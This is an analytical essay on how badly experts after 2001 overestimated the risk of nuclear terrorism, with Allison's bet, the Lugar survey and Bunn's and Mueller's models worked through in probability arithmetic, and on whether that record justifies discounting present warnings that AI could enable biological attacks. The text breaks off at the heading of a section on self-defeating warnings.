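# What the failed forecasts of nuclear terrorism imply for claims that AI will enable mass-casualty weapons

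## The argument for a discount and the terms it uses

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people in Western governments and universities feared that terrorists would soon use one. They most feared nuclear terrorism, which here means a non-state actor setting off a nuclear explosion. Prominent experts put the chance of such an attack within ten years at 20 to 50 percent or more, but no attack came. People now give a similar warning about artificial intelligence (AI), that it will give small groups or even individuals the help they need to kill on a large scale, most likely with a disease.

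In the September 2026 issue of the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst at the think tank New America, asked whether past hype about terrorists and WMD holds lessons for the age of AI.

Bergen argues that terrorists failed in the past because the barriers were so high. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that recruited scientists, and the Islamic State, which for a time ruled millions of people, got no further than crude chemical weapons. AI and synthetic biology may now lower those barriers. Bergen adds that making a new virus still takes special laboratories, and that terrorists have mostly stuck to guns and trucks because those work. Still, he writes that the new danger "feels like a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because the alarm now comes from the leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians.

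Overestimating a threat and underestimating it can both do serious harm. According to Bergen, fear of terrorists with WMD helped lead the United States to invade Iraq, where the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 civilians. The officials who took the country to war had dismissed warnings about al-Qaeda in the summer of 2001.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Bergen's reason has some merit. A company that tells the public its product might help someone start an epidemic invites regulation and lawsuits, and people don't usually invent damaging facts about themselves. But the contrast he draws is too sharp. Politicians have also raised the alarm about AI. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) recall in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak warned of AI-assisted biological weapons before his 2023 summit on AI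 safety, and that President Biden ordered an inquiry into the danger at about the same time. After 2001, experts as well as politicians warned of nuclear terrorism, and the ten-year odds on an attack came from the experts. The political scientist John Mueller, a persistent critic of that alarm, blamed "politicians and the terrorism industry" in the subtitle of his book *Overblown*, which Good Authority's *The hypothesis that dare not speak its name* discusses.

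Industry leaders also have reasons to overstate the danger. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, the head of OpenAI accused his rival of frightening people to sell a model, though that quarrel was about hacking, not disease. A commentary in Time attributes the companies' safety work to both genuine concern and the risk of legal liability. Liability might also explain some of the starker language. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) notes that Anthropic told a regulator its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a company has good reason to list every danger it can think of in a regulatory filing.

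The head of an AI company is well placed to say what a model can answer, but judging whether anyone exists who wants to use the answer, and could, requires knowledge of terrorists and laboratories. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's admission, in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), that it has "a limited understanding of the threat actors". Outsiders disagreed about how to interpret five cases of suspected biological misuse that the company published in September 2026. According to Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, people from security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down.

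Bergen relies on a June 2026 open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bergen quotes its statement that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. In the next sentence, the signatories called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed". They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will erode, but gave no probability. They asked only for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers, and added that the case for it does not depend on any particular view of AI. Like Bergen, Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* repeated the claim about virologists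 but left out the caveat that the evidence is mixed.

Besides AI industry leaders, the letter's signatories include biosecurity specialists, former defence officials, the heads of DNA-synthesis firms and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. This range makes the letter more credible than a purely corporate warning. It also means that signing commits them to fairly little about how likely an attack is, since the sceptics could not have signed otherwise.

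### The argument in four premises

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same history in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in the same journal four months before Bergen's article. They recall that Tony Blair warned of terrorists with WMD, and that Barack Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack through "a few key strokes on the computer". No one can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists were using knives and vehicles. The paper suggests that fear of AI can be seen as "the latest iteration of a tradition of security rhetoric".

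As a pattern this is suggestive. To bear on a probability it has to become an argument, and the argument (hereafter the *discount argument*) needs four premises:

1. Experts put the risk of nuclear terrorism far too high.
2. They did so through faults of judgment, and not because they had bad luck or because prevention worked.
3. The same faults act on present claims about AI.
4. The two threats are alike enough for the error to carry over.

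**Conclusion:** we should lower present estimates of AI-enabled attacks.

Premise 1 needs some qualification. An expert who gives an attack a 20 percent chance of happening within a decade also gives an 80 percent chance that none will, so a decade without an attack doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

Any defense of premise 2 must account for self-defeating forecasts, which are warnings that prompt people to prevent what was predicted. If a doctor warns a smoker that he is heading for a heart attack, and the man quits and never has one, we wouldn't say the doctor had exaggerated. Similarly, if the forecasts frightened governments into securing nuclear material after 2001, they may partly explain the absence of nuclear terrorism since then.

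Premise 3 requires a specific fault and some evidence of it in the present case. Glazzard and his co-authors suggest the "availability cascade", a term they take from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which people who often hear a claim come to think it more likely, and so repeat it. This could certainly happen with AI, but that possibility doesn't show that it explains what a particular biologist believes after testing a particular model.

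On premise 4, a sceptic's own observations can count against the sceptic's case. Lentzos and colleagues, who think that talk of AI and bioweapons contains plenty of hype, argue that living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage of weapons work, and that the skill to handle them is a greater barrier than getting the material. A nuclear bomb depends on fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which no amount of advice can supply. If skill is the main barrier to biological weapons, a machine that teaches skill would therefore do more to help someone build one than it could ever do for a nuclear bomb.

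The premises also have to hold together. Someone who gives each of them 80 percent, granted the ones before it, should accept the whole chain with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. (This doesn't leave 59 percent for the view that the warnings are right. If the discount argument fails, present estimates stay where they were, well founded or not.)

### Dismissing, shrinking, or asking for evidence

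"Lower the estimates" can mean quite different things, and people who cite the old forecasts often slide between them.

Dismissing the claims about AI on the record of failed forecasts alone would require believing that expert warnings carry no information, which is far more than the discount argument claims. The defence analyst Al Mauroni comes close to such a dismissal in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, which opens with "Here we go again" and draws on a 2005 critique by Milton Leitenberg, who found the bioterrorism studies of the day full of spurious statistics and exaggerated consequences. But most of Mauroni's case rests on the steps that Leitenberg listed: getting the right strain, handling it, growing it, storing it and scaling it up, and dispersing it. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle steps, but holds that getting the strain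 and dispersing it remain big obstacles. That may be correct, but it does not depend on what anyone forecast about nuclear bombs. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who stress that terrorists prefer cheap and reliable methods, still conclude in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that dismissing technological adaptation "would be a mistake". Their example is 11 September, when the attackers combined two familiar methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in a way that nobody had tried before.

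A more moderate reader accepts the claims but lowers the probabilities attached to them, which is the natural form of the discount argument. If past experts said 30 percent where 3 percent would have been right, and current experts overestimate by the same factor, an estimate of 5 percent should fall to about half a percent. This discount is hard to apply because nobody ever observed the "right" figure of 3 percent. It also requires a current estimate to reduce, and the June letter, for one, contains none.

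The mildest conclusion is a demand for better evidence. Glazzard and his colleagues ask researchers to work from evidence and show restraint about catastrophe scenarios. Lentzos and colleagues want a structured assessment by states, independent experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a related demand without the scepticism. It argues that scores on tests of AI models leave the risk to society unclear until someone converts them into a risk assessment, where experts can at least see which premise they disagree about. This conclusion requires much less than the full argument for a discount. If confident experts once gave high numbers that nobody could check, it is reasonable to ask the next group to show how they reached theirs, even if the first group turns out to have been merely unlucky.

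The evidence is limited. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. The most decisive further evidence would be an attack, so anyone who asks for better evidence should say what would count short of one. Otherwise, the request amounts to a dismissal.

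### The terms

**Nuclear and radiological weapons.** A nuclear weapon explodes through a chain reaction in fissile material and can destroy a city. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", only scatters radioactive material, typically with an ordinary explosive. Osama bin Laden once boasted to a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had fissile material. Bergen thinks this was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste. Such waste might be used in a dirty bomb but could not produce a nuclear explosion. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that there has been no terrorist attack of either kind so far.

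**Uplift** is how much more likely someone is to succeed at a task with AI than with only the other means available, such as the internet. If 5 novices in 100 can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 10 in 100 can when they also have a chatbot, the chatbot has doubled their chances. If 10 in 100 succeed either way, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answers look impressive. An attack takes many steps, so uplift on one procedure doesn't necessarily mean uplift on the whole attack.

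**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10 of every 100 days to which she gives a 10 percent chance of rain. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts. The nuclear forecasts are hard to judge this way because the experts who spoke about the same decade were all forecasting the same outcome, so ten experts who gave high odds do not count as ten independent misses.

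**A base rate** is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past. If a river has flooded a town in 4 of the last 100 years, the base rate is 4 percent a year. According to Transformer, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, were the deadliest bioweapon in modern American history, so the count of biological attacks that killed thousands in the United States over that period is zero. A count of zero doesn't make the probability zero, but it gives a forecaster a starting point. The Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* complains that one warning about foreign-born terrorists called the threat elevated without saying what baseline it was elevated above.

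**A reference class** is the set of past cases from which one takes a base rate or a record of forecasting error. The size of the discount depends on which cases it includes. It could contain only forecasts of nuclear terrorism, or it could also include forecasts about states. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that after India's 1974 test the CIA judged that ten more nations had the potential and the incentives to go nuclear, but the expected wave of proliferation never came. Mueller uses a much wider class. In his annual peace address at PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, he said that every foreign policy threat of recent decades that people came to accept as significant had been "unwisely exaggerated". That class seems to justify a large, almost automatic discount. But it contains only threats that people accepted, so it leaves out the ones they missed. Mueller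 concedes in PRIO's *The Dangers of Alarmism* that the world underrated Hitler's Germany. Including that case and September 2001 would change the average error.

### From one year to ten

Some forecasts give a chance per year and others a chance per decade, and comparing them takes a little arithmetic. Multiplying by ten is wrong (at 15 percent a year it would give 150 percent). The way to do it is to work out the chance that nothing happens. If the probability of an attack in any one year is *p*, the chance of a quiet year is 1 − *p*, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, and the probability of at least one attack in the decade is

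*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of at least one attack in the decade. The formula *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10) converts a ten-year probability *P* to an annual probability *p*.

| Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
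| 2.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 6.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% |

An expert who estimated a 20 percent chance over the decade was implying about 2.2 percent a year, and one who estimated 50 percent was implying about 6.7 percent.

The formula assumes the same risk every year, which is doubtful for AI because the systems keep improving. If the risk changes, the chance of at least one attack is one minus the product of each year's chance of no attack. Five years at 1 percent followed by five at 3 percent give 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.97^5, or about 18 percent.

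The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows *p*. Suppose she thinks terrorists are equally likely to be nearly helpless (0.1 percent a year) or quite capable (10 percent a year). Her average is about 5 percent a year, which the formula converts to 40 percent for the decade. If she instead converts each case to a ten-year probability and then averages, she gets (1 + 65) / 2, or 33 percent. The second figure is correct because quiet years would be evidence that the terrorists are nearly helpless.

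## The nuclear terrorism forecasts after 9/11 and what happened

Experts' forecasts of nuclear terrorism covered different events over different periods, and some came with conditions. Whether the experts put the risk far too high depends on these details, which people who quote the numbers often get wrong.

### Allison's forecast and his bet

In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defence, published the book *Nuclear Terrorism*. He argued that a terrorist nuclear attack was inevitable on the current path, but that governments could prevent one at modest cost. Critics replied that an attack could not be both inevitable and preventable. Allison answered with a calculation borrowed from the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one within fifty years is 99.5 percent. Cutting the annual chance to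 1 percent lowers that to 39.5 percent. This answers the critics, but it also makes "inevitable" a weak claim, since any steady risk makes an attack nearly certain over a long enough period.

Allison (2018) recalls in an article also called *Nuclear Terrorism* that the book's referees wanted to know how likely an attack was. He therefore added his best judgment that, without significant new preventive action, terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within the following decade. In The Washington Times' *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?* (2008), he gave the deadline as 2014 and said the forecast assumed governments stayed "on autopilot, doing no more and no less than they are doing today".

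Allison also bet colleagues 51 dollars to their 49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen before 31 December 2014. He lost, and says he was happy to. If *p* is the probability of an attack, his expected gain was 49*p* − 51(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero when *p* is 0.51. So the bet made financial sense only if he thought an attack at least 51 percent likely. (The stake is also small enough that a man might risk it to make a point.)

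Allison's forecast was about a world in which governments did nothing new, but the bet, as he describes it, had no such condition. By his own account, governments went on to take thousands of preventive steps, so the forecast was never strictly tested, even though the bet was settled. If he expected his warning to work, he should have asked for better odds.

In 2018, after listing what had lowered the risk since 2004 and what had raised it, he wrote that his gut feeling was a 51 percent or higher chance of an attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024. He called this the second flip of the coin, for the decade that began in 2015. But he was writing from the standpoint of late 2017, when three of the ten years had already passed without an attack. A 51 percent chance works out to about 6.9 percent a year over ten years, and about 9.7 percent a year over the remaining seven. Taken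 literally, his forecast implies that he thought each year had become more dangerous than in 2004, despite everything governments had done. I suspect he just reused his earlier number.

 This time he attached no condition, and he had already counted the preventive work to date. No attack came by the end of 2024.

In the same article, Allison concedes that he "may have slipped from analysis to advocacy" and says the central point isn't whether the odds are 51 percent or 15 percent. The difference matters a great deal for judging his calibration, though it may not be central for a government deciding whether to guard its uranium.

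### The Lugar survey

Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had helped create the American programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of WMD, and 85 answered, including Allison. Lugar sought experts on both the right and the left, wrote to several dozen abroad, left out officials serving in the administration, and promised not to attribute individual answers.

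For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) asked experts for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The mean answer was 16.4 percent for the next five years and 29.2 percent for the next ten, and the medians were 10 and 20 percent. Lugar described the experts as "much more pessimistic" about the longer period, but a constant risk would produce almost the same figures, since 16.4 percent over five years compounds to 30 percent over ten.

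The mean is well above the median because a few people gave very high numbers. Of the 79 experts who answered the ten-year question, four said 100 percent. Without those four, the mean falls to about 25 percent, while the median should hardly move. One expert said zero, and 49 answered between 10 and 50 percent. On the five-year question, 32 of 82 experts put the risk at 5 percent or less, including six at or near zero, while nine put it at 50 percent or more. A decade without an attack could disprove only the four ten-year forecasts of 100 percent.

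Lugar's question also covered attacks by states, so a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would have counted. He asked separately whether terrorists or a government would be the more likely attacker, and 67 of the 85 experts, or 79 percent, said terrorists. That 79 percent is a share of experts, not a probability, so multiplying it by 29.2 percent to get 23 percent doesn't give the average forecast for nuclear terrorism. For example, one of the 67 might have thought there was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack, and a 60 percent chance that terrorists would be behind it if it happened, which makes the chance of nuclear terrorism 12 percent. The average for terrorism alone must have been lower than 29.2 percent, but we can't tell from the published answers by how much.

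About three quarters of the experts said terrorists might get a weapon, or the material for one, by buying it on the black market. The experts thought, by 45 to 37, that terrorists were more likely to build a bomb from stolen or purchased material than to acquire a finished one.

The respondents also estimated how many new countries would get nuclear weapons. The median answer was two within five years and four within ten. At most one did, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. This miss may be more informative than the absence of an attack, because the size of the error can be measured for a count but not for a single yes-or-no event. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), written near the end of the first five years, one respondent looked back at "our pessimistic findings".

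Lugar warned that he had not meant to conduct "a scientific poll of the entire national security community". Dan Diller, who had worked on the survey with him, told Booker, Baxter and Scouras (*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2024) that it was meant as a "hearing" of experts whom the senator and his staff knew and had selected. Lugar telephoned some of the experts himself to encourage them to reply. The answers therefore show what a prominent group thought in 2005 and can't be generalized to the whole profession.

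Most later documents that cite the survey ignore this. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected the citations in the appendix to the same study. One 2005 paper gave the 29.2 percent as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, though Lugar had asked about the whole world. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran a headline about a 70 percent chance of "a nuclear terrorist act". Lugar's 70 percent was for a WMD attack of any kind, and Booker and colleagues could not work out how he arrived at it.

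### What Garwin and Perry told Congress

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, testified in March 2007. According to the transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), he called a terrorist nuclear explosion quite likely, "maybe 20 percent per year probability, with American cities and European cities included". When a congressman asked him to repeat the figure, Garwin confirmed that he meant a nuclear explosion in the next year, not a dirty bomb, and added, "Could be 10 percent, not 100 percent."

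Garwin's figure of 20 percent a year compounds to 89 percent over ten years, and the lower figure of 10 percent compounds to 65 percent. His forecast is therefore much more alarming than Allison's, especially as he was counting only Western cities. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control specialist who published the transcript, thought it "a bit much". He would have put the risk about ten times lower, at roughly 2 percent a year, because fissile material is so hard to get. That still comes to 18 percent over a decade. Lewis took the danger seriously, and had co-written an article called "The Bomb in the Backyard".

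William Perry, a former secretary of defence, told a House subcommittee that July that the greatest danger of the day was "that a terror group will detonate a nuclear bomb in one of our cities" (Perry, 2007, *Testimony*). The only probability he gave was Allison's, which he misstated. He said Allison had put the likelihood of a bomb going off "in one of our cities this decade" at "fifty percent", but Allison's estimate covered the whole world and applied only if governments did no more. Perry's own estimate may have been higher than Allison's, since Allison reported in The Washington Times that Perry thought the book underestimated the risk.

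Allison was not careful with other people's numbers either. In that article he quoted Garwin's 20 percent but left out the "maybe" and the suggestion that it could be 10. He also cited the mean of the Lugar survey, which he had answered himself. The high forecasts thus rested on fewer separate judgments than a list of them suggests, and they tended to lose their qualifications as people repeated them.

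### A model, and the sceptics

Matthew Bunn, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, published a calculation in 2006 that showed where his number came from. Arms Control Wonk reproduces the inputs. Bunn supposed that there were two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30 percent chance per year of trying to get a bomb or fissile material. They might steal it from outside, use an insider, buy it on the black market or persuade a state to supply it. Weighting the success rates of these routes by how often a group would choose each one gives

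0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.20.

A group that succeeded then had a 40 percent chance of turning what it had into a working weapon and, if it did, a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore had a 5.6 percent chance (0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7) of ending in a nuclear explosion. With two groups making a combined 0.6 attempts a year, the risk was just over 3 percent a year, or about 29 percent over ten years.

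Allison pointed out that Bunn's ten-year estimate was identical to the mean of the Lugar survey. The agreement shows little, because Lugar's experts were including attacks by states and Bunn offered his inputs only as "one plausible estimate". Assuming one capable terrorist group instead of two lowers his figure to 16 percent.

John Mueller, a critic of alarm about terrorism, also multiplied probabilities, but his estimate was at the opposite extreme. *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller 2008) treats a nuclear plot as a long series of barriers. The plotters must obtain highly enriched uranium, recruit scientists, keep the project secret, build a working device, move it and set it off, and failure at any step ends the plot. A reply to sceptics from the Belfer Center, Allison's institute at Harvard, quotes Mueller as calling the likelihood of a terrorist bomb "vanishingly small".

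This kind of reasoning easily produces tiny probabilities. A plot with twenty steps succeeds about once in a million tries if each step has a 50 percent chance of success, about once in 3.5 billion if each has a 33 percent chance, and 12 percent of the time if each has a 90 percent chance. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about the typical step. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, but a group good enough to steal uranium is probably better than average at the rest. If just one group in a thousand had a 90 percent chance at each step, and all the others had no chance, the average chance of success would be about 1 in 8,000.

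Earlier warnings also supported Mueller's case. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that Robert Oppenheimer warned in 1946 that three or four men could smuggle in the parts of an atomic bomb and blow up New York. In the early 1970s the physicist Theodore Taylor called the problem of atomic terrorism "immediate". Taylor's warning looks like a failed forecast in retrospect, but Oppenheimer's is harder to count as one because he described what a few men could do and gave neither a probability nor a date.

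Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. The lowest they list is Mueller's, at one in three billion a year, and the highest is Allison's, at more than one in two a year. The figure for Allison is wrong because his forecast covered a decade, which works out to about 7 percent a year. Correcting it hardly narrows the range, because Garwin's estimate of 20 percent a year is still 600 million times Mueller's.

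Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one with too little relevant data for any probability to mean much. Bunn, for example, could draw on only two groups that had tried to buy nuclear material, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and neither had succeeded. Downes and Hobbs also object that terrorists adapt to new defences, while the probabilities in a model like Bunn's stay fixed. They would rather use models to find out where analysts disagree.

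This criticism undermines both the forecasts and any precise claim about how far they were too high. A government that declines to state a probability still has to decide how much to spend on guards and detectors, which means acting on a guess about the risk.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster and date | Event | Period | Probability | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere | To end of 2014 | Over 50% | Governments do no more than in 2004 | No attack; he lost his bets |
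| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere, by terrorists or a state | 5 years | Mean 16.4%, median 10% | None | No attack |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Same | 10 years | Mean 29.2%, median 20% | None | No attack |
| Bunn, 2006 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere | 10 years | 29% | His illustrative inputs hold | No attack |
| Garwin, March 2007 | Terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city | Next year | 20%, "could be 10" | None | No attack |
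| Lewis, April 2007 | Same | Per year | About 2% | None | No attack |
| Perry, July 2007 | Terrorist nuclear explosion in an American city | "This decade" | 50%, attributed to Allison | None stated | No attack |
| Mueller, 2008 | Terrorist nuclear explosion | Per year, according to Downes and Hobbs | 1 in 3 billion | None | No attack |
| Allison, 2018 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere | To end of 2024 | 51% or higher | None | No attack |

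Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of the attacks in the Lugar survey had occurred. As of October 2026, the nuclear attacks still had not occurred, and no non-state actor had ever set off a nuclear explosion. This is easier to verify than many questions about terrorism, which depend on secret plots and disputed definitions, because everyone would know about a nuclear explosion in a city.

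The first premise of the discount argument, that experts put the risk far too high, fits some of these experts much better than others. Garwin expected an attack on a Western city within a few years, and Allison twice gave better than even odds. But the median expert in the Lugar survey gave only a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack by a terrorist or government in the next ten years, and no such attack occurred in that period.

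## What two decades without an attack show: luck, prevention or error

Allison does not accept that his 2004 forecast was wrong. In his 2018 article, he compares it to a coin weighted to land heads 51 percent of the time. A single tail is weak evidence against that weighting, because such a coin lands tails 49 percent of the time and gives two tails in a row about a quarter of the time. He writes that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show statistically that his estimate was incorrect.

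His arithmetic is right. If the risk of an attack is 51 percent per decade, the chance of two decades without one is 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. A statistician who rejects a claim only when the results had less than a 5 percent chance of happening would need 42 years without an attack to reject this one. But a forecast can lose a lot of credibility before anyone refutes it, and we can measure the loss by comparing it with a rival forecast. If a rival puts the risk at 1 percent per decade, the chance of two decades without an attack is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98, which is about four times 0.24. Two such decades therefore multiply the odds in favour of the rival by about four. Someone who found the two forecasts equally plausible in 2004 should now give the rival a probability of 80 percent, and someone who favoured Allison's by nine to one should now give the rival 31 percent.

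The coin is also a misleading comparison because Allison tells us its weighting, so a run of tails shouldn't change what we expect from the next toss. Nobody knew how likely nuclear terrorism was, so years without an attack should change the estimate. Suppose that in 2004 Allison saw a 60 percent chance that terrorists were very capable, with an 85 percent chance of carrying out an attack within a decade, and a 40 percent chance that they were nearly hopeless, with a 1 percent chance. His overall estimate would have been 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 51 percent. A decade without an attack is much more likely if the terrorists are nearly hopeless, so the probability that they are very capable would then fall to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.396), or about 19 percent. His estimate for the next decade should therefore be about 17 percent. It could stay at 51 percent only if he had been nearly certain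 about the terrorists' abilities from the start or thought that the danger had grown since.

### Which forecasts the quiet years rule out

To find the highest annual risk *p* that is still compatible with *T* quiet years, we set (1 − *p*)^*T* equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *T* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *T*.

By the statistical rule of three, if nothing has happened in *T* years, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual risk is roughly 3/*T*, because any higher risk would have had more than a 95 percent chance of producing at least one event in that time.

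Twenty-five years have passed since September 2001, so the bound is 3/25, or 12 percent a year (11.3 percent if calculated exactly). That rules out Garwin's 20 percent a year, which would leave a 0.4 percent chance of 25 years without an attack. The 6.9 percent a year implied by Allison's forecast remains possible, since it would leave about a 17 percent chance.

The table below applies each forecast to a 20-year period, assuming the annual risk stayed the same. Most of the forecasters made no claim about a period that long.

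| Forecast | Risk per year | Chance of no attack in 20 years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20% | 1% | 14 |
| Garwin's lower figure | 10% | 12% | 29 |
| Allison | 6.9% | 24% | 42 |
| Bunn | 3.4% | 50% | 88 |
| Lugar survey, median (includes attacks by states) | 2.2% | 64% | 135 |
| Lewis | 2% | 67% | 149 |
| Rival estimate of 1% a decade | 0.1% | 98% | about 3,000 |

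The bound depends on when we start counting. No non-state actor has ever set off a nuclear explosion. Counting from the first bombs in 1945 gives a bound of 3/81, or 3.7 percent a year, which would rule out Allison's figure too, but it assumes that the risk was the same in 1950, when only two countries had the bomb, as in 2005. Counting from the Soviet collapse in 1991, when weapons and material became much harder to keep track of, gives 8.6 percent, which doesn't rule out Allison's figure.

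Two decades without an attack don't show that Mueller was right either. His estimate of one in three billion a year makes such a period practically certain, but a chance of 1 percent a decade would still make it 98 percent likely. The record therefore gives almost no reason to prefer his estimate to one about three million times higher.

### The Johns Hopkins test of the Lugar survey

Booker and colleagues, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, compared the answers to the Lugar survey with what happened afterwards. They took the midpoint of each range of answers and calculated the chance of no attack over one to four successive periods. An expert's estimate of a 15 percent risk over five years implies a 52 percent chance of four such periods without an attack, while an estimate of 55 percent implies only a 4 percent chance.

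They concluded that if the experts had been good predictors, the vast majority would have answered 10 percent or less. This seems too harsh. An answer of 15 percent implied that the actual outcome was slightly more likely than not, and only answers above about 53 percent put its probability below the usual 5 percent threshold. Another table counts only the experts who answered exactly zero as correct, but an answer of 10 percent isn't a mistake just because no attack followed.

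The same table uses the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no events is *e*^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. The survey's average for a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2 percent, and *e*^(−0.292) is 0.75, which matches the table. The table wrongly lists 0.82 for both chemical and radiological attacks, whose averages of 30.5 and 39.8 percent give 0.74 and 0.67. The combined ten-year figure should be 0.72, not 0.76. These corrections make the absence of attacks a little more surprising than the table suggests, though they don't affect the nuclear figure.

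The method also treats the survey's 29.2 percent as an expected number of attacks, when it is a probability. The chance of no attack is therefore 100 − 29.2, or 70.8 percent, so a decade without a nuclear attack was the likely result on the average expert's estimate. Booker and colleagues describe the five-year averages as no better than flipping a coin, because over fifteen years those averages imply about a 50 percent chance of no attack. But that doesn't show the forecasts were poor, since events to which well-calibrated forecasters give a 50 percent chance happen about half the time.

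They also updated the survey's averages using Bayes' theorem, which combines an earlier belief with new data. They used a smooth curve (a beta distribution) fitted to the experts' answers as the earlier belief and the absence of attacks as the data. The ten-year average fell from 29.2 to 23.2 percent, and the five-year average from 16.4 to 12.8 percent. The averages fell because a period without an attack counts most against the highest answers. An expert who said 100 percent drops out, and one who said 50 percent keeps half the weight of one who said zero.

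They offer this "for purposes of illustration only", since they doubt the quality of anything built on the survey, but it gives a sense of scale. If the fall to 23.2 percent reflects one decade without an attack, the fitted curve carries as much weight as about four decades of observation, and a second such decade would lower the average to about 19 percent. Someone who started with the average estimate of Lugar's experts should therefore have lowered it by only about a third.

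Some of the survey's answers may not have been true forecasts. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of the 79 experts answered between 50 and 59 percent, but only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts chose exactly 50. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and a decade without an attack doesn't show that they were wrong. Lugar published only charts of the answers, so nobody can check whether the experts who said 50 here gave the same answer to the other questions.

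### Why 79 experts are not 79 tests

Lugar's 79 experts were all forecasting the same event. If the true risk was 20 percent, the chance of no attack was 80 percent, the same as if only one expert had been asked. If each had instead given a 20 percent chance to a different, unrelated event, and those forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.8^79, or about one in 45 million. If none had then happened, we would be sure that the experts were far too pessimistic.

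The survey also asked about biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and Booker and colleagues count none on the scale the questions described. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the survey's ten-year averages would imply only a 20 percent chance that none of them happened (0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602). The absence of all four is therefore stronger evidence that the forecasts were too pessimistic than the absence of a nuclear attack alone. But the four are not fully independent, because a group with the money and scientists for one kind of attack would be more capable of the others too.

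Premise 1 of the discount argument is that experts put the risk far too high. This is therefore true of Garwin and more likely than not true of Allison, but two decades without an attack are only slight evidence that it is true of the typical expert in the Lugar survey.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

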